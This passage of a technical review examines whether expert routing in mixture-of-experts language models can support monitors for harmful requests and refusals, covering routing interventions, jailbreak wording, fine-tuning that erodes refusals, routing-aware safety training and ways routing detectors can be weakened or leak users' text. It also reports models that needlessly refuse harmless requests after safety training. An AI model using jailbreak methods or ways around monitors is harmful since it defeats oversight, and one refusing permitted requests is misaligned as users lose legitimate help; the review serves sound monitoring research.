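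However, Avinash did not control for vocabulary. Coding prompts share words that stories lack, and shared words affect routing most in early layers. In a code-writing test, *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) measured a first-layer routing similarity of 0.83 between occurrences of the same token, against about 0.09 for different tokens. Avinash's categories separated best in deeper layers, around layer 13, which suggests that vocabulary is not the only cause. But a classifier that reads the words might separate the categories just as well, and Avinash did not test one.

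The control for prompt length is only partial. Dividing by the total removes the raw count, and the model generated 32 tokens for every prompt. But those 32 tokens make up a larger share of the record when the prompt is short, so differences in typical prompt length between categories could still affect the signatures.

### A four-part test

Suppose someone claims that a model routes legal advice differently from other text. Four checks would show how much the claim is worth:

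1. A matched control compares inputs that differ only in the property at issue. Here, that could be pairs of passages about the same contract, similar in length and wording, where one gives advice and the other only describes the contract.
2. A held-out domain shows whether the pattern carries over. A classifier trained on contract law should also work on divorce law. Splitting one set of prompts at random is much weaker, because both halves share the same vocabulary.
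3. An intervention changes which experts run, leaves the input text alone, and measures what happens to the output.
4. A comparison with random experts repeats the intervention on other experts that run about as often and get about as much weight. Almost any forced change disturbs a model somewhat.

A detector can work from correlation alone, so it mainly needs the first two checks. If legal advice reliably comes with a certain route, the detector works whether or not the experts on that route process legal content. But a correlation that depends on vocabulary will fail once a user rephrases the request. The other two checks are needed to support a claim that the experts produce the behaviour, or that switching them off would stop it.

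Avinash's study does not fully include any of the four. Its simulated routing is a kind of random comparison, but it tests whether a pattern exists and does not show what the experts do.

### The same token in different contexts

A strict way to control for the current word is to keep it fixed. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) recorded the highest-scoring expert in each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B for 500 colons. The resulting paths were visibly different for colons in Python type annotations, before lists and in clock times.

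*Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* applies the same idea to the token that ends a reply. The study sampled 64 attempts at each problem from Qwen models and compared the routes at that final token for ten problems. Fewer than 5% of the nearest neighbours by route belonged to a different problem. Near the start of the answer, attempts with similar routes also tended to give the same answer. That agreement doesn't show that the answer is correct, because many attempts can make the same mistake.

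Both results show that routes carry information about context, but not that routes track a token's function, because the surrounding text also differs between, for example, Python code and a timetable. A tighter comparison would be between the colon in a time such as 3:10 and the colon in a ratio such as 3:1.

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) tested whether routing follows syntax or word frequency. Routers often separate function words, such as "the" and "and", from content words, but function words are also the most common words in English, so the split could reflect either. Ternovtsii and Bilak therefore looked at the 50 most frequent content words, which would group with function words if routing followed frequency and with other content words if it followed syntax. Syntax fit the routing better in all eight layers, and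 its advantage tended to grow with depth. The result also held for 15 pairs of function and content words of similar frequency.

Ternovtsii and Bilak call this a frequency-to-syntax gradient, in which early layers sort words by frequency. But by their figures, syntax already leads frequency in the first layer, so the gradient is in the size of that lead. Their models are small, at 76 to 84 million parameters, about 1/250 the size of gpt-oss-20b. The models also have an unusual design in which the router and the experts share a geometric space, and each expert reads one direction of the hidden state and writes one direction.

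### Whether paths mean more than experts

Ye and colleagues make the stronger claim that a whole path has one meaning, even though single experts mix unrelated uses. They recorded the paths that about 10 million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens took through layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b. Tokens with identical paths often had related meanings. One group contained "overseas" and its Chinese equivalents, and another contained words for cholesterol, sugar and fat in three languages.

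Nine layers with 32 experts each allow $32^9$ paths, or about 35 trillion, so a path can be far rarer than a single expert. A path can therefore raise the probability of a topic by more than eightfold, which is the limit for one active expert in this model.

However, a long path may never recur. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) measured the variety of paths in a model with 24 layers and 16 experts per layer. Over about 7 million tokens, the paths had an entropy of 22.2 bits, equivalent to 4.8 million equally common paths. A monitor that looked up exact paths through every layer would mostly find no match. Matching shorter stretches of layers or measuring the similarity between paths would work better.

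To explain why paths group by meaning, Ye and colleagues split each hidden state into a part that the router can read and a part that it cannot:

$$x = x_{\text{vis}} + x_{\text{blind}}, \qquad W x_{\text{blind}} = 0$$

Here $W$ is the router matrix. In gpt-oss-20b, the router uses at most 32 of the 2,880 directions in the hidden state, one for each expert. Information confined to the other directions doesn't affect that layer's routing, so a record of that routing can't capture it. It may still affect routing in the next layer. The part of the hidden state that the router doesn't use predicted the next layer's top expert with 65–75% accuracy, compared with about 35% for the part it does use.

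The team then grouped tokens by each part separately and sampled 100 groups of each kind. An automated scorer found at least 95% of each kind interpretable. Ten tokens from a visible-part group included 4.3 different tokens on average, compared with 1.1 for a blind-part group. So the part that the router reads groups different words with similar roles, but its groups are no easier to interpret.

This is better evidence for the explanation than for the headline claim. Ye and colleagues grouped hidden states, not recorded paths, and did not score single experts on the same scale. They also don't report how many tokens fall into groups as coherent as their examples. Almost any slice as small as the visible part might lose surface detail, and they report no comparison with a random slice.

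### Languages that share experts

Translations are a better-matched control because the meaning stays fixed while all the words change. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared passages in 12 languages with their English versions, using OLMoE (7 billion parameters), gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Phi-3.5-MoE (42 billion).

For each passage and layer, they averaged the router's softmax weights over all tokens. Call the result $q$ for English and $q'$ for the other language, and let $m$ be the average of the two. Their measure of divergence is equivalent to

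$$D = \frac{H(m) - \bar{H}}{\log N - \bar{H}}$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which is higher when the weights are spread over more experts, and $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy of $q$ and $q'$. Suppose a layer has four experts and the router splits the weight for English evenly between experts 1 and 2. The divergence from English is 0 for a language with the same split, 0.5 for one split evenly between experts 2 and 3, and 1 for one split evenly between experts 3 and 4.

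Divergence was generally high in the first and last layers and low in the middle. Phi-3.5-MoE was an exception in its first layer, where it used the same few experts for every language. OLMoE, which its developers trained for English, showed the pattern clearly only for languages it handles reasonably well, such as French and Chinese. When the team compared mathematical and medical text with general English text, the pattern reversed, with the largest differences in the middle layers. A monitor for subject matter should therefore rely more on middle layers, because routing in the early and late layers partly reflects the language the user writes in.

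The models also answered reading-comprehension questions more accurately in languages whose middle-layer routes were closer to those for English. The correlation between this accuracy and routing divergence from English ranged from −0.80 to −0.95 in OLMoE and from −0.40 to −0.60 in gpt-oss-20b. Twelve languages is a small sample, and related languages share both routes and training text.

To look for a causal link, the team picked out experts that ran much more often on English mathematics than on general text. They then raised those experts' scores, or forced them to run, while the model solved mathematics problems in ten other languages. They changed only middle layers and between 9 and 22 experts per model:

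| Model | English, before | Other languages, before | Other languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 89.6% | 68.9% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 95.2% | 76.4% | 78.0% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 88.0% | 57.5% | 58.9% |

English scores fell slightly in all three models, so the intervention did not improve mathematics in general. Scores on medical questions rose by about one point. Moving the intervention slightly outside the middle layers lowered accuracy, and switching experts off never raised it. The team chose the layers, threshold and strength separately for each model, and because the gains were so small, some of the improvement may come from that choice.

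Even at face value, the intervention closed only about 5–13% of the gap to English in mathematics. Routing seems to be one cause of weaker performance in other languages, but probably a minor one.

### What happens when researchers force or remove experts

In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) tested directly whether paths control the output, mostly in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They found the path that colons in clock times usually take, then added a constant to the score of each expert on it while the model continued a Python type annotation. Digits rose from 9% of the generated characters to 79%. When they added the same constant along a random path instead, digits made up 2%.

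Paths for topics had a much weaker effect. The team built a religion path from Chinese words and measured its effect on English ones, so the model could not score well by repeating the words used to build the path. Religious words were 7 times as likely as under a random path, and 12 times as likely on a held-out word list. But their probability rose only from 0.1% to 0.8%, and the generated text hardly changed. Of nine topics, only religion and money showed strong effects, and six showed no reliable effect. The team suggests that digits spread because each one makes another more likely. Forcing the digit path for only the first four tokens still produced 60% digits.

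The added constant also pushed the chosen expert's weight to about 0.96, whereas a top expert normally gets about 0.42. When its weight was close to normal, the religion expert still raised the probability of religious words, though the result for the held-back list was no longer statistically reliable. In OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the religion path had little or no effect.

Forcing a model to use an expert shows what that expert can do, but testing whether the model needs it requires removing it. Removal tests have mostly not shown such a need. Athmaram and colleagues removed single experts that the router had chosen and found no reliable topic-specific loss. Ternovtsii and Bilak did find selective losses in their small models. Blocking one expert cut the probability of time-related words by 34%, while blocking a random expert changed nothing. But this is a weak comparison because a random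 expert is idle about 99% of the time, as their models run at most a dozen of the 1,024 experts in a layer for each token. A fair test would block a random expert that was in use.

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, asked whether routing statistics can identify the important experts. They ranked the active experts in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite by four measures, such as how often each one runs, and compared the effects of removing the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked. Across 60 combinations of measure, layer and model, no ranking reliably predicted which removal would hurt more. Redundancy among the experts explains much of this. In the OLMoE layers they tested up to layer 9, removing seven of a layer's eight active experts lowered the probability of the correct next token by only about 8% on average. The same removal in the last layer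 lowered it by about 35%. An overseer therefore can't assume that the experts that ran most often mattered most.

Natural changes in routing may also have little effect of their own. Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation*, ran models on questions with and without a worked example in the prompt. They split the change in each layer's expert output into two parts:

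$$\Delta y = \sum_i (g'_i - g_i)\,E_i(x) \;+\; \sum_i g'_i\,\big(E_i(x') - E_i(x)\big)$$

The primed symbols belong to the run with the example. The first sum is the effect of changing only the routing weights, and the second is the effect of giving the experts a different hidden state. On medical questions, the team added the first sum to runs without the example in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. This changed 3–4% of next-token choices, less than half as many as the example itself did. Random noise of the same size produced 58–74% of that effect. The direction of the second sum mattered far more.

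These results are compatible with the digits that Athmaram and colleagues produced, because their intervention was much stronger than any natural change in routing. The natural change accompanies the change in the hidden state, so a detector can still use it. But a large difference between two routes is poor evidence that the experts themselves made the model behave differently.

### Whether the chosen route was better than the alternatives

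A router may also pick experts that a token doesn't require. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, using four models of 7 to 30 billion parameters. They took correct solutions to hard mathematics problems and tried 32 alternative routes for one token in one layer. Each alternative used the same number of experts as the original route, drawn at random from the router's 32 highest-scoring experts. They scored each route by the probability that the model then gave to the next token in the correct solution.

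The results for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B depend heavily on how predictable the next token is:

| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability under the alternatives | Above 90% | 50–90% | 50% or less |
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Chosen route is the best of all 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Probability under the chosen route | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
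| Probability under the best route | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |

The choice of route barely matters for most tokens, but for fragile tokens a better route almost always existed, by an average of 20 percentage points. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the router is uninformative where the choice matters most. They attribute this to training, which adjusts the scores of the experts that ran and gives no information about how the others would have done.

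The 20-point gap exaggerates the problem because the best of 33 routes, picked after seeing the right answer, will beat any single route even if all are equally good on average. The chosen route did about as well as the average alternative. On fragile tokens, it ranked in the top ten 37% of the time, compared with 30% by chance. The router's choice therefore looks typical of nearby routes.

The team also retrained only the last layer's router to favour the better routes, using about 2,000 correct solutions. Two models then solved slightly more competition problems when given several attempts, so their routing had some room for improvement. But the gap on fragile tokens stayed at about 20 points, as expected if it came mostly from picking the best of many routes. In a routing record, a change of experts at an uncertain token is weak evidence that the model needed a different kind of processing.

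### How the studies do on the four checks

| Study | Main models (parameters) | Matched control | Held-out domain | Intervention on routes | Random comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avinash | 7 billion | No | No | No | Simulated routing only |
| Ye and colleagues | 7–106 billion | Same token | No | No | Not for paths |
| Bandarkar and colleagues | 7–42 billion | Translations | English to other languages | Yes | Brief, without figures |
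| Ternovtsii and Bilak | 76–84 million | Word frequency | No | Yes | Yes, but mostly idle experts |
| Athmaram and colleagues | 30 billion | Same prompts | Chinese to English, held-back words | Yes | Yes, including matched experts |
| Caruzzo and colleagues | 7–30 billion | Same questions | Medicine and mathematics | Yes | Noise of equal size |
| Yoon and colleagues | 7–30 billion | Same token | Other mathematics and science tests | Yes | Random alternatives |

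All of these interventions used models with at most 42 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. The little evidence on scale is mixed. Caruzzo and colleagues measured the size of the routing part of the change relative to the hidden state. On medical questions, this ratio rose from 1.9% in the Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters to 3.0% in the one with 235 billion, but fell from 2.7% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite to 1.2% in the much larger DeepSeek-V2.

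## Checking whether routes differ for harmful requests and refusals

The routing record for a request about stealing someone's identity will probably differ from the one for a request about baking bread. The difference could come from the request's topic, its harmfulness, or the model's decision to refuse. These often don't occur together. For example, a bank's fraud team asks harmless questions about identity theft, and models sometimes refuse harmless questions and answer harmful ones.

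To find out which of these affects routes, researchers have to hold the others fixed. The studies so far use four kinds of comparison:

| Comparison | Topic | Harmfulness | Model's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests and unrelated harmless ones | Changes | Changes | Usually changes |
| A harmful request and a harmless one on a similar topic | Similar | Changes | Usually changes |
| A harmful request in plain and in disguised wording | Same | Same | Often changes, and so does the wording |
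| A refusal and a compliant answer to one harmful request | Same | Same | Changes |

Disguised requests, usually called jailbreaks, reword a harmful request so that the model is more likely to answer it.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Hidden states give some reason to treat harmfulness and refusal as separate. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model for English and Indian languages. They used 100 harmful requests, each with a harmless counterpart, in English and five Indian languages. To get a direction associated with harm in each layer, they subtracted the average hidden state for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones. They computed a refusal direction similarly, from answers in which the model refused or complied.

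The harm directions for English and the Indian languages were nearly the same in layer 11 of 19, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). The similarity between harm and refusal directions was close to zero in every layer. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would also score close to zero, so this shows that the signals differ, but not that the model actively separates them. The change that accompanied refusal was much larger in the last layers than in the middle ones.

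For each layer and language, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts whose use correlated most strongly with harmfulness. In layer 11, the English list shared five to seven experts with each Indian language. In the last layer it shared at most two, compared with about one expected by chance. Overlap also peaked in the middle layers and fell sharply at the end in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The middle layers are therefore better for detecting harm across languages, as they are for detecting subject matter. In Sarvam-30B's last layer, the experts associated with particular categories of harm still overlapped about three times as much as chance would predict, so the topic remained visible across languages even though harmfulness did not.

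Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, examined hidden states in four models and found that refusals in gpt-oss-20b respond to harm, but that the model's written reasoning can lead it to refuse or to comply. Such a reasoning model may decide well after the end of the prompt, and routes recorded only while it reads the prompt would then miss the decision.

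### The claim that a few experts carry refusal

If a model depended on a few "safety experts" for its refusals, an overseer could monitor whether those experts run. *SAFEx* (2025), an influential source of this idea, reports that several open-weight models have one small group of experts that identifies harmful content and another that controls the refusal. Researchers have found that altering experts can weaken a model's refusals.

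An expert can contribute to refusals without being a useful warning signal. In Sarvam-30B, one of the main contributors to refusal is a shared expert, which runs on every input.

*SAFEx*'s method of grouping experts is also open to question. Its identification group contains experts that are often active on both plain and disguised harmful requests, while its control group contains experts that are often active only on the plain ones. Neither definition excludes experts that are just as active on harmless requests, and the study found that routes for harmless requests resembled those for plain harmful ones. Some "control" experts may therefore just process ordinary wording, which the disguised requests lack.

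Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, checked how concentrated the differences in routing are. They recorded the routes at the last five tokens of each of 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. When they counted only the router's top choice in each layer, a few experts in gpt-oss-20b were much more common on one set than on the other, which looks like evidence for safety experts.

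However, gpt-oss-20b runs four experts per token, and the first had only about 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. Counting only the first leaves out most of what the layer did. Marbut and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with all the selected experts and compared the entropy, which is low when a few experts account for most of the difference. These are averages over three settings of the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request:

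| Model | Entropy, top expert only | Entropy, all selected experts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.48 | 2.04 | +38% |
| OLMoE | 2.05 | 2.95 | +44% |
| Mixtral | 3.23 | 3.19 | −1% |

Marbut and colleagues conclude that the apparent concentration in gpt-oss-20b largely disappears. The direction of the change supports this, but "largely" seems too strong. If the entropy covers all 768 experts in the model, an even spread would score at least 6.6, so the differences are still quite concentrated at 2.04. Mixtral hardly changed because its differences were already spread out when the team counted only the top expert.

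Marbut and colleagues also tested whether the experts with the largest routing differences were the ones whose outputs carried the strongest refusal signal. Across the three models and three system prompts, the rank correlation ranged from −0.35 to 0.32. Only in gpt-oss-20b did experts with large routing differences do significantly better than randomly chosen ones. They suggest that routing differences may identify experts that respond to harmful content, while other experts produce the refusal. The experts might also respond to topic, since the harmless prompts did not match the harmful ones in subject.

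Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, looked for safety-related experts in Mixtral using only ten harmless and ten harmful prompts. Mixtral has 32 layers of eight experts, or 256 experts. Siddiky measured each expert's share of the selections in its layer, which would be 0.125 if the router used all eight equally. Siddiky assigned an expert to one group of prompts if its average share was at least 0.05 higher for that group than for the other and was not very small.

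By this rule, 216 experts were shared, 22 were associated with harmless prompts and 18 with harmful ones. The overall distributions were also very close. Covering 80% of the selections took the 176 most-used experts on harmless prompts and the 174 most-used on harmful ones. Siddiky concludes that the differences are subtle and spread across the model.

Even the 40 experts that showed a preference are weak evidence, because the study used only 20 prompts. A few unusual topics among ten prompts could account for many of the preferences. Siddiky also chose the thresholds by hand after looking at the scores, and did not compare two random groups of harmless prompts, which would also differ somewhat. The study agrees with the Mixtral figures from Marbut and colleagues, but Mixtral has eight large experts per layer, so it is a poor guide to models with hundreds of small ones.

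### One request with opposite responses

In *RARE*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) came closest to separating the effect of the response on routing from that of the request. They gave three models a harmful request followed by either a refusal or a compliant answer, and recorded the routes while each model processed the response. As a control, they compared refusals of different harmful requests.

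For each layer, they combined the router weights over all the tokens of each response, listed the eight highest-ranked experts for each, and counted how many experts appeared on both lists. They also measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of router weights, which is 0 when the weights are identical. This divergence is the numerator of the measure that Bandarkar and colleagues used to compare languages.

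| Model | Shared experts out of 8, opposite responses to one request | Shared experts out of 8, refusals of different requests | Divergence, opposite responses to one request | Divergence, refusals of different requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.92 | 5.34 | 0.043 | 0.247 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.18 | 6.71 | 0.014 | 0.349 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.84 | 5.79 | 0.005 | 0.031 |

In all three models, the routes changed more when the request changed than when the response switched from refusal to compliance, although the difference in shared experts was small in Qwen3.

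The size of the effect is surprising. Routes in early layers depend heavily on the current word. Refusals use different words from compliant answers and often share stock phrases with each other, so the opposite result might have been expected in those layers. The request stays in the model's context and may strongly influence the routes of later tokens, but confirming that this explains the result would require a breakdown by layer and token.

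The averages could also hide differences in routing. For example, the routes for refusal and compliance might differ in the first few words of a response, which make up a small share of its tokens. Because the researchers supplied both responses, the experiment measures how a model processes a refusal rather than how it decides to refuse.

In a second comparison, Zhang and colleagues placed a fixed text designed to induce refusal before ordinary coding and translation requests. The routing divergence between requests with and without this text was only 0.01 for one task and 0.03 for the other. The divergence between coding and translation requests was 0.41 without the text and 0.34 when both had it. This contrast exaggerates the role of topic, because coding and translation requests also differ in wording, whereas adding the text leaves the words of the original request unchanged.

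The third comparison paired harmful requests with harmless rewrites in similar wording. For example, a request for instructions on stealing an identity became one for getting a legal identity. The routes diverged by 0.10 within these pairs, compared with 0.24 between random harmful requests and 0.23 between random harmless ones. So making a request harmless shifted routes about 40% as much as switching to a completely different request. Some of that shift must come from the changed words, and some pairs also differ in subject.

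A difference of this size may still be enough for a trained classifier. *RouteScan* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC above 0.91 on kinds of harmful request that were absent from training. But the measurements from Zhang and colleagues make it doubtful that a routing record can show how the model responded. If nearly all of gpt-oss-20b's eight leading experts are the same whether it refuses a question about identity theft or answers with instructions, a summary of those experts will look almost the same in both cases. An overseer could use this summary to decide which requests deserve attention, but would need the text or the hidden states to find out whether the model had helped.

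Zhang and colleagues do not rule out that some experts are tied to particular behaviours. A detector that reads router weights token by token might find differences that disappear when the weights are summed across tokens. To show that it works, researchers would have to test it on refusals and compliant answers to the same requests.

### Safety training that takes routes into account

Work on training provides the best evidence that routes do matter for refusal. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, measured how routes for harmful requests change when someone trains a finished model further on new data. The more the routes drifted from the original ones, the more often the model gave unsafe answers. Drift and unsafe answers both increased even when the new data was harmless. An overseer should therefore recalibrate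 a routing detector after any further training, including training unrelated to safety.

The correlation alone doesn't show that the drift caused the unsafe answers, because almost anything that changes steadily during training would correlate with them. But Kim and colleagues also intervened. During the further training, they penalised the model for changing its router weights at the last token of harmful requests. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over layers:

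$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p$ holds the original router weights and $q$ the current ones. If the original model split its weight evenly between two experts and the current one splits it 90–10, the penalty is about 0.51. The penalty is 0 if the weights haven't changed.

When the new data included harmful examples, OLMoE's rate of unsafe answers to a set of harmful requests rose from 0% to 62%. With the penalty on changes in routing, the rate was 5%. In gpt-oss-20b, the penalty reduced the rate from 84% to 7%. These results are good evidence that the method protects refusals, but weaker evidence that the routes themselves produce them. Routers take the hidden states as input, so penalizing changes in routing also discourages changes in the hidden states.

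Preserving routes cannot repair a weakness that the original model already had. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to make models refuse disguised requests that the models previously answered. They argue that ordinary safety training, which adjusts all the parameters, can teach the router to send these requests to experts that already produce refusals, while leaving the experts that helped answer them much the same. An attacker who finds another way to activate those experts may then get an answer.

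Their method, RASA, works from pairs of prompts: a plain harmful request that the model refuses and a disguised version that it answers. For each expert, it subtracts how often the expert runs on the refused prompts from how often it runs on the answered ones, and it selects the experts with the largest differences. Training then alternates between two steps:

1. With the routers fixed, it trains only the selected experts, so that the model refuses the disguised requests.
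2. With the experts fixed, it trains the routers to treat disguised requests more like the plain ones that the model refused.

The second step minimises

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\bar p_l^{\,\text{refused}} \,\|\, \bar p_l^{\,\text{answered}}\big)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and each $\bar p_l$ is the average of the router weights in layer $l$ over one set of prompts. The refused prompts serve as a fixed target, and only the routes for the disguised prompts move.

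Liang and colleagues trained OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B on three types of disguise together and tested them on harmful requests that they had kept out of training:

| | OLMoE, before | OLMoE, after | Qwen3, before | Qwen3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses, first type of disguise | 47% | 100% | 4% | 100% |
| Harmless responses, second type | 10% | 100% | 4% | 100% |
| Harmless responses, third type | 24% | 98% | 9% | 100% |
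| Needless refusals of harmless requests | 17% | 24% | 5% | 24% |
| Score on MMLU | 38% | 42% | 74% | 81% |

The models kept their general ability, but Qwen3 refused nearly five times as many harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous. Models given ordinary safety training did much worse, needlessly refusing 50–97% of such requests. Protection also depended on the disguises seen in training. When Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3 on the third type of disguise alone, it gave harmless responses to 0% of requests using the first type and 6% using the second. An attack that adapted over several turns still succeeded about half the time, even against a version of the method extended for conversations.

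To test the shortcut hypothesis, the researchers recorded the original OLMoE's routes for disguised prompts and made the trained models follow those routes while reading the prompt. This reduced the share of harmless responses from 99–100% to 54–61% in models given ordinary safety training, but only from 100% to 94–96% in those trained with RASA. The original model's share was 10–47%, so about half to three-quarters of the gain from ordinary training depended on the new routes.

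The comparison favours RASA, however, because RASA changed the model's routes much less. Their divergence from the original was 0.004 to 0.006, while ordinary training produced a divergence five to nine times as large. Restoring the old routes therefore disturbed the RASA model much less. The large drop after ordinary training might partly come from forcing trained experts to work in combinations they were no longer suited to.

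Liang and colleagues also tried to show that they had selected the right experts. Returning those experts to their original parameters cut the rate of harmless responses from 100% to 31%, while resetting randomly chosen experts left it at 92%. But RASA had trained only the selected experts, so most of the randomly chosen ones would have had no changes to undo. Better evidence comes from a separate run, in which training random experts instead damaged general ability and increased needless refusals. This suggests that the selection at least limits the side effects.

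Even so, the selected experts may not be the ones that detect harm or determine whether OLMoE refuses. Between 86% and 96% of the selections fell in the first four of its 16 layers, where routes depend heavily on the words themselves. Disguised prompts have unusual wording, so the method may mostly find the experts that process that wording.

The most useful result for monitoring is that the routes changed very little. On one type of disguise, OLMoE went from 10% harmless responses to 100% with a routing divergence of 0.006. The model wrote its own responses here, so this supports the finding of Zhang and colleagues without relying on supplied text. RASA's second step also works against any detector that relies on the gap between answered and refused requests, because it trains the routers to close that gap.

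## Recording routes and building a detector from them

Even a weak relation between routes and harmful requests could be useful if a detector can pick it up with little computation. Building a detector requires collecting routes from a running service, and the level of detail recorded affects the resources needed, the users' privacy and what the detector can learn.

### What to log

The fullest record holds the router's score for every expert, at every token and layer, including the experts that did not run. A smaller one lists only the selected experts. The smallest counts how many times each expert in each layer was selected during a request, as in Avinash's routing signatures.

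Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, give the storage cost for a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters, which selects 8 of 256 experts in each of 48 layers. At 4 bytes per selection, the list of selected experts takes 48 × 8 × 4 = 1,536 bytes per token. The same arithmetic gives the other rows below, assuming 2 bytes per score and 4 per count:

| Record | Size for a request of 33,000 tokens | What it leaves out |
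|---|---|---|
| Scores of all experts | 811 MB | Parts of the hidden state that the router does not use |
| Selected experts | 51 MB | Also the weights and the margins |
| Totals for the request | 0.05 MB | Also the order of the tokens and which experts ran together |

At about four characters per token, the text would take only 0.13 MB, so even the list of selected experts is several hundred times larger. The list could be stored in less space, since a number that identifies one of 256 experts fits in a single byte.

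Collecting the list adds little overhead because the model has already computed it. Yang, Shi and colleagues put the overhead of logging during text generation at under 3%. According to RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a description of a training system, the serving program SGLang can already return the selected experts along with the text.

Totals are the easiest to keep for every request, but a single total mixes the prompt, the written reasoning and the answer. Keeping a separate total for each would take little extra work and would show whether a change came before or after the model started to reason. Totals also leave out how much each expert affected the output. Siddiky estimated this for Mixtral from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each expert. Importance was concentrated in far fewer experts than the counts were, but its overall distribution was again similar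 for harmful and harmless prompts. That study gives little reason to do the extra computation.

### Who can see the record

A model's developer can log everything while running it, and so can a host, meaning any company that serves an open-weight model on its own machines. An outside auditor sees only what the developer or host shares, and a customer normally sees only text. A customer who downloads an open-weight model becomes its host and can log every score.

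Giving an auditor expert numbers instead of users' messages can still expose what the users wrote. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* shows that the full list of selected experts can be turned back into text. The study ran gpt-oss-20b on 100 million tokens of web text, cut into 32-token pieces, and trained a second network to recover the tokens from the selections in all 24 layers. On new text, the second network's top prediction was correct for 91.2% of tokens. A simpler network that used one token's selections at a time was correct for 63.1%.

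A rough count of information explains why this works. Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of about 201,000 takes 17.6 bits. The study estimates that the selections for one token hold up to 206 bits, although the true figure is lower because layers partly repeat the same information.

The attack requires many examples of text paired with selections from the same kind of model. The study did not systematically test longer passages or try to transfer the attack to another model. Replacing some of the selections with random ones lowered the accuracy but did not stop the attack. The study recommends protecting token-by-token selections in the same way as the text, so an auditor who is not allowed to read users' messages should not receive these selections either.

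### Why the same text can take different routes

A detector learns from records made at one time and then classifies records made later, possibly with different software. Developers have studied how much routes change between runs because the changes disrupt reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training rewards the good ones. One program usually generates the answers and another updates the model, and the two can select different experts even with the same parameters.

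Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the disagreement in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, an inference program, then passed the same text through Megatron, a training program. About 10% of the routing decisions differed. Each token passes through 48 routers, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer.

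The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. With four digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. Programs choose the order to suit the hardware and the number of requests they are processing together, so results can vary even within one program. The error stays tiny in most calculations, but in a router it can change which of two nearly tied experts is chosen, so that one program runs experts 2 and 7 and the other runs 2 and 8.

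The remedy is to record which experts the model uses during generation and make the training program use the same ones. In tests by Ma and colleagues, this halved the gap between the two programs' token probabilities, bringing it close to that of a dense model, and reduced speed by about 3%. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes this replay as the most important change specific to mixture-of-experts models for keeping reinforcement learning stable. A developer who trains this way already has most of the software needed for a routing monitor.

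An overseer who has kept only the text cannot recover the exact original expert selections by running the text again in other software. This matters less for totals. In a request of 100 tokens with 8 experts selected per token, a layer makes 800 selections. If one expert changes for 10% of the tokens, only 10 of the 800 selections change, a little over 1%.

Some serving methods deliberately change routes so that requests in a batch share experts, which reduces the time spent loading experts from memory. In *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025), each token first gets a few of its own highest-scoring experts and then extra ones that other tokens in the batch are already using. *BASE* (2026) limits how many experts the software may load for the whole batch. Under either method, the route for a user's request depends partly on the other requests in the batch. Logging the original scores as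 well as the final selections shows which experts the router scored highest in each layer, although scores in later layers also shift once an earlier layer has run different experts.

Updating the model can also change its routes. Kim and colleagues found that routes for harmful requests drift even when the new training data is harmless. A routing record should therefore include the versions of the model and the serving software, the number format, and any batch-sharing method. Running a fixed set of test prompts after every change would show whether the detector's scores have changed.

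### How RouteScan turns GPU activity into a risk score

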